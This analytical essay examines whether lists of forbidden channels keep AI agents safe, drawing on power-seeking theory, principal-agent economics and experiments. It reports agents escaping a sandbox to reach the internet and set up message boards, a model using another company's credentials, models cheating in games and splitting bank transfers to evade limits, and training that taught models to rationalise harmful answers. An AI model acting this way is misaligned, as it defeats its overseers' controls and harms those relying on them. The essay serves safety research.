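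OpenAI's first repair also failed. The company had rebuilt the package service by 8 July, but agents regained internet access and set up a new message board that same day. This is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems, because the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the original message board and so weren't trying to prevent another.

Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents in one training run that contributed to the model increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. An agent that finds an overlooked channel in training may therefore learn to look for more of them later.

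Each explanation seems right for a different kind of channel. Testing can deal with channels that designers already know about, such as an internet connection, but it can't rule out undiscovered flaws in a shared service, which more capable agents are more likely to find. Designers could remove the shared service, for example by giving each sandbox its own copy of the packages it needs, so that they wouldn't have to predict what agents might do with the service. OpenAI is also adding barriers so that an agent that takes over one service can't reach the internet through that service alone.

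For protected lists, the size of an undercount matters as much as how often it happens. If a list covers six channels, an overlooked internet connection can add many more, not just a seventh. Mythos 5 started with one open connection. It tried and failed to get a phone number and the money to pay for one, then used a free email provider, a software registry and a security company's credentials. A list written for six channels would have covered almost none of this, but a single working block on the connection would have closed all these channels.

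## Is the condition a property of the environment or of the objective?

Whether a protected list works depends on the environment and the objective together, and also on how capable the agent is. The argument that it depends on the environment alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A protected list works only if it covers every harmful channel that the agent can reach and that its objective rewards it for using.
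2. Permissions and dynamics (how the environment responds to what the agent does) determine which channels the agent can reach.
3. Training environments offer few such channels, and open deployment offers many.
4. Therefore, the environment determines whether a list works, and the objective does not.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the objective is part of the first premise. Suppose a company runs two agents in its live cloud account, with the same permissions and the same list, which protects only site speed. One agent has to lower the bill as far as it can, and the other to report which servers cost the most. Only the first has a reason to delete backups, so the list fails only for that agent, even though both run in the same environment.

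If the agent, its objective and the list all stay the same, only a change of environment can make the list stop working. Companies often change only the environment, because they test an agent in a sandbox and then deploy it. But changing the agent's instructions can also make the list stop working, even if the environment stays the same.

The stronger conclusion could still hold if nearly every useful objective led an agent to the same channels, since the company's choice of objective would then hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 is a result of roughly this kind, because it covers every proxy that omits at least one attribute. But its condition depends on what people value as well as on what is scarce, and it applies only to an agent that pushes its proxy close to the maximum. Many agents can achieve their objectives without pushing that far.

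### Objectives that leave most channels alone

A bounded objective is one the agent can fully achieve, after which it gains nothing by doing more. Suppose the company asks the agent to save $1,000 a month instead of asking for the lowest possible bill. If the company has idle servers that cost $1,200 a month, the agent can delete them and stop. If the idle servers cost only $300, the agent has to save another $700, and deleting the backups may be the easiest way to do it. So whether a bounded objective is safe can depend on what is in the account.

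Even in the first account, the agent could meet the target by deleting backups, because a dollar saved on storage counts as much as a dollar saved on idle servers. A bounded objective lets the agent avoid harmful channels but doesn't give it a reason to.

A short horizon rules out channels that take time to produce a benefit. If the company scores the agent only on tomorrow's bill, the agent gains nothing from a discount that a supplier might agree to next month, or from building a reputation on a marketplace for agents. It still gains from deleting backups tonight. Short horizons therefore help most against plans that turn one resource into another over many steps, and least against a single destructive command.

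*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts gridworlds for agents that work through text, attributes reward hacking to the objective. It concludes that the behaviour is a structural consequence of optimising proxy objectives with capable models, not a result of particular training choices. That may be right, but researchers usually build such gridworlds to contain a harmful way of earning reward, and an agent with the same proxy would have nothing to exploit in a grid without one.

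### Do most objectives favour the same channels?

The best mathematical support for this idea comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that always choose the best possible actions for their reward function, and defined an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. In a state *s*, this is

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

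where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from there onwards, and γ again sets how much later steps count. The average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for a starting point the agent didn't choose, and the fraction at the front turns a total over many steps into a weighted average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state forever and the average reward there is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

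Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states, so their main results don't rely on random rewards. If one action gives the agent a copy of every option that a second action would, plus some others, then under certain conditions at least as many of the reassigned reward functions favour the first action as favour the second.

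Suppose an agent can finish in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. It cares only about where it finishes, and no two states have the same reward. Across all the ways of assigning those rewards to the states, shutdown is the best outcome in one out of ten. If there are a thousand possible final states, it is the best outcome in one out of a thousand. An agent usually has more possible final states in open deployment than in a sandbox, so a larger share of objectives should favour staying switched on there. Turner and colleagues expect more complex environments to create stronger incentives to seek power, although they don't prove it.

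The results come from the structure of the environment, but they also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right, and the right-hand room offers more options. If the agent cares only about its next step, this advantage disappears, because each room is equally likely to be the better next step when the rewards are independent and have the same distribution.

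Seeking power can also delay reward. In another example, the action that led to more power was best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, and an action that led to less power was best for the rest.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting the ways rewards could be reassigned tells us little about how a trained agent will behave. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped the two values, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

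He also describes a variation in which designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding pointless states. If they wouldn't, perhaps because a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, then the number of states was a poor guide to behaviour in the original example too.

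An environment's rank has a similar weakness, since an analyst can raise it by splitting one attribute into forty. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They accept that some reward functions are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify good ones, but they think it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad mainly targets the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A protected list can fail on a much smaller scale. If an agent's objective omits backups and the agent gains a few dollars by deleting them, the company loses its backups. This argument requires only one such objective, not a count of all possible objectives. But Thorstad's objection does undermine the attempt to rescue the stronger conclusion that the designers' choice of objective makes no difference.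 Designers don't choose objectives at random, so a result about most objectives can't establish that conclusion.

Thorstad is less persuasive when he argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a model would do with tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

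### Channels the agent can't find

The second premise is incomplete because an agent has to find a channel before using it. Turner and colleagues note that anyone could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say everyone has the power to win.

They illustrate this with an environment that has two branches. The left branch leads to two final states and the right branch to three, so the right offers more options. But reaching two of the three states on the right requires one particular action each, out of 10^(10^10) possible actions. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find either, so for this agent the left branch effectively offers two options and the right only one.

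The set of open channels therefore depends on the agent as well as on permissions and dynamics. A company could replace its cloud-bill agent with a more capable model, leave the environment and the objective unchanged, and discover that its list no longer works because the new model finds a token that the old one missed.

An agent's ability also affects the third premise. In OpenAI's sandbox, for example, the number of usable channels was low only for agents that couldn't find its undiscovered flaws.

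### What employers do when work is hard to measure

Employers can influence what an employee does by changing the rewards or restricting the options. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how these two methods interact.

In part of their model, an employee divides time between the employer's task and several private activities, such as personal phone calls. The employer pays a commission on measured performance. It can forbid a private activity but can't limit the time spent on a permitted one, because a ban on personal calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the working day. The employee keeps doing each permitted activity until a little more of it would be worth no more to them than the commission they could earn by spending that time on the main task. All the time spent on private activities comes out of the main task.

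Suppose an hour of the main task is worth $10 to the employer. A private activity is worth $14 an hour to the employee at first, and its value falls steadily as the employee does more of it. If the commission is $8 an hour, the employee stops when the value has fallen to $8. The activity is then worth $11 an hour on average, which is more than the $10 the employer loses, so allowing it is best for the two of them together. If the commission is only $2, the employee continues until the value has fallen to $2. The average is then $8, so the employer should ban the activity.

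The best commission, α, depends on how well the employer can measure performance:

α = *p* / (1 + *r*σ²/*t*′).

Here *p* is what an hour of the main task is worth to the employer, *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and *t*′ is how much the employee's time on the main task changes with the commission. If measurement is poor, a high commission makes the employee's pay depend largely on luck. The employer should therefore pay a lower commission and forbid more activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

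They also cite evidence from the electronics industry, where some firms employed their own salespeople and others used independent representatives. The best predictor of which a firm used was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson sold. Where this was hard, firms tended to employ their own salespeople, perhaps because they could more easily stop employees from selling other companies' products.

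This is theoretical support for treating the condition as a property of the environment, because restrictions can make up for a poor objective. But how many restrictions an employer needs depends on how good the objective is. A company that could measure everything it cared about would have little reason to limit the agent managing its cloud bill to a few channels.

Another option is to weaken the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect teaching creative thinking. When an important part of a job is hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage, with no reward even for the parts the employer can measure well.

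The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because the employer in the model knows every private activity and what it is worth, while nobody has such a list for the internet. But the employer forbids everything outside a chosen set of activities, and a company can copy this policy without knowing what it has excluded, if the restrictions hold.

Using a related model, Balmaceda (2011, *Job Design and Incentives*) finds that firms give workers narrower jobs to stop them from gaming performance measures, and have less reason to do so when moral standards motivate the workers. If training could give an agent an equivalent of these standards, a company could safely leave more channels open.

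### A sealed room and a short horizon

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a theoretical agent that would have no reason to seek power in the outside world. Their design restricts both the environment and the objective.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and gives it rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero for any remaining steps. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode, and that reward is fixed before its actions can affect anything outside the room.

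The design needs both parts, as the table shows.

| | The agent cares only about this episode's reward | The agent also cares about later rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The room stays sealed during the episode | It gains nothing by affecting the outside world | It may persuade the operator to do something outside that pays off later |
| The room is open | It may use the outside world to raise its reward before the episode ends | It may do either |

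A company could build something similar for its cloud-bill agent by letting it only recommend changes, scoring the recommendations before anyone carries them out, and training it to maximize only that score. The agent would then gain nothing from the effects of the changes, but it would still gain from making a recommendation look better than it was. Cohen and colleagues accept that their agent has the same problem, an incentive to give the operator convincing answers whether or not they are correct. They think trial and error could fix this because the failure would not be dangerous.

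Sealing the room and ending the episode work only if the agent also believes that it can't gain anything outside. It might instead believe that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which would give it a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour explanations of the world that need less memory during an episode. They assume that modelling events outside the room as well as inside it takes extra memory. They prove that, if this is true, the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless explanation approaches one as the penalty for using memory increases. As modest support for the assumption, they found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

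The guarantee holds only eventually, and the agent would take far too much computation to build. Still, the design is a clear case where both the environment and the objective must be restricted.

### Experiments that vary the environment, the model or the instructions

Evidence from real models also suggests that the condition depends on both the environment and the objective. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* gave two models the same instructions with and without tools. The models were asked to make bank transfers under a limit of $1,000 each, with a rule against splitting a larger payment to get round it. The 1,500 runs covered five types of request and three conditions: without tools, with tools that allowed forbidden transfers, and with tools that blocked them. The table shows how often the models attempted or made a forbidden transfer when they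 had tools.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Presented as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

The paper treats access to tools as a primary cause of the violations. But a model can't make transfers without tools, so it is fairer to compare the violations with what the models said when they had none. Llama never recommended breaking the rules, while Mistral did so for up to 18% of requests, depending on the type. Llama's results suggest a gap between what it said and what it did. In one example, one of the two models refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them.

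The same table is also evidence against the environment-only view. Both models had the same two tools and the same rules throughout, so the number of channels can't explain why Llama's rate ranged from 12% to 85%, or why Llama broke the rules in 63% of plain requests and Mistral in none. Both models are well behind the current frontier, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and the opportunity to cheat. Twelve models played text games and had access to a simulated file system where the researchers had planted ways to cheat. A program recorded each time a model used one.

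| Way to cheat | Average rate | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Read a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Insert text into what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

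Averaged over the four ways to cheat, the models' cheating rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%, but these averages hide large differences between methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to exploit a bug and by far the most likely to manipulate its opponent, so a company that tested it only with bugs would have thought it unusually honest.

By a rough calculation from Roth and colleagues' figures, the way to cheat accounts for about 39% of the variation among the 48 rates (twelve models and four ways to cheat), and the model accounts for about 14%. The other 47% comes from models responding differently to particular opportunities, and from chance, since some of the rates come from only 25 runs. These shares would change with a different selection of models or games, but neither factor alone explains most of the variation. SABENCH's rates of unauthorised changes also varied both by model and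 by how the records were connected.

Models differ in ability as well as in what their makers trained them to achieve, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Changing only the instructions comes closer to doing so. When Roth and colleagues told five of the models to follow the rules, or explicitly forbade cheating, all five cheated less, but none of these instructions eliminated cheating. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference, and two of them cheated less.

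The environment can also affect behaviour without changing the number of channels. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when they had fewer guesses at a word puzzle, although the ways to cheat stayed the same. A sandbox with easy tasks may therefore make a list look adequate even if the sandbox has every channel that deployment has.

In another test, three models played ten rounds of the word puzzle and could remember earlier rounds. They often needed several rounds to discover the hidden solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. This supports the point that a channel counts only once the agent has found it. A short test can therefore miss a channel that the agent would use routinely in a longer deployment.

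### Do habits from training carry over?

Training shapes what the agent pursues, and the channels in the training environment influence the result. The argument that the condition is a property of the environment leaves out this influence, because it treats the objective as fixed when the agent moves from training to deployment.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on a second set of coding tasks and on short text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts phrases like "grateful".

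A second experiment rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. The behaviour spread somewhat to requests rewritten as code, but barely to requests rewritten as stories or left in plain language. The training also penalised the model for answering harmful plain-language requests, so this limited spread is less reassuring than it sounds.

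Before either experiment, Khursheed and colleagues had trained some copies of the model to follow rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks, although they cheated less than the original model on the text tasks. After 60 steps they answered 60% of harmful requests, which was less than the original model, but they had almost caught up after 120. They often reasoned that the rules didn't apply. One copy, for example, decided that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". Such reasoning appeared in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model that had never learned the rules.

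So a training environment with an exploitable channel can change what an agent pursues, even if its designers have already taught it not to use such channels. This means the environment and the objective are not independent causes.

Some other studies found broader effects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites several, including Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), as evidence that after learning one narrow kind of misbehaviour, models can begin to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports mixed results from models that had learned to cheat. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini sabotaged oversight more often than one that hadn't learned to cheat, but a version of GPT-4o scored 0% on the paper's main measure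 of misalignment, although an internal feature linked to a toxic persona had become more active.

Good behaviour may also generalise. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes training models on a range of beneficial traits, after which they did better on measures of alignment outside the training tasks and were harder to steer into bad behaviour. If this held for agents with live accounts and money, a short list of rules might be enough in an environment with many channels, because the agent would avoid most harmful channels without a rule against each. That would be a strong argument for the importance of the objective.

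But according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, the good behavior learned from such training would have to carry over to new tools and supporting software, and also to new situations. An agent that moves from a sandbox to a live account usually faces both changes at once.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats the change from training to deployment as one of the less worrying problems, because developers can keep training a model on deployment data. This should help with frequent harm that people notice and can undo. It would help less with a channel that an agent uses once in a thousand runs, since the damage would come before the correction.

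More training could also make things worse if the score still omits something people care about. An agent still rewarded only for reducing a cloud bill would learn from the live account that deleting backups lowers the bill.
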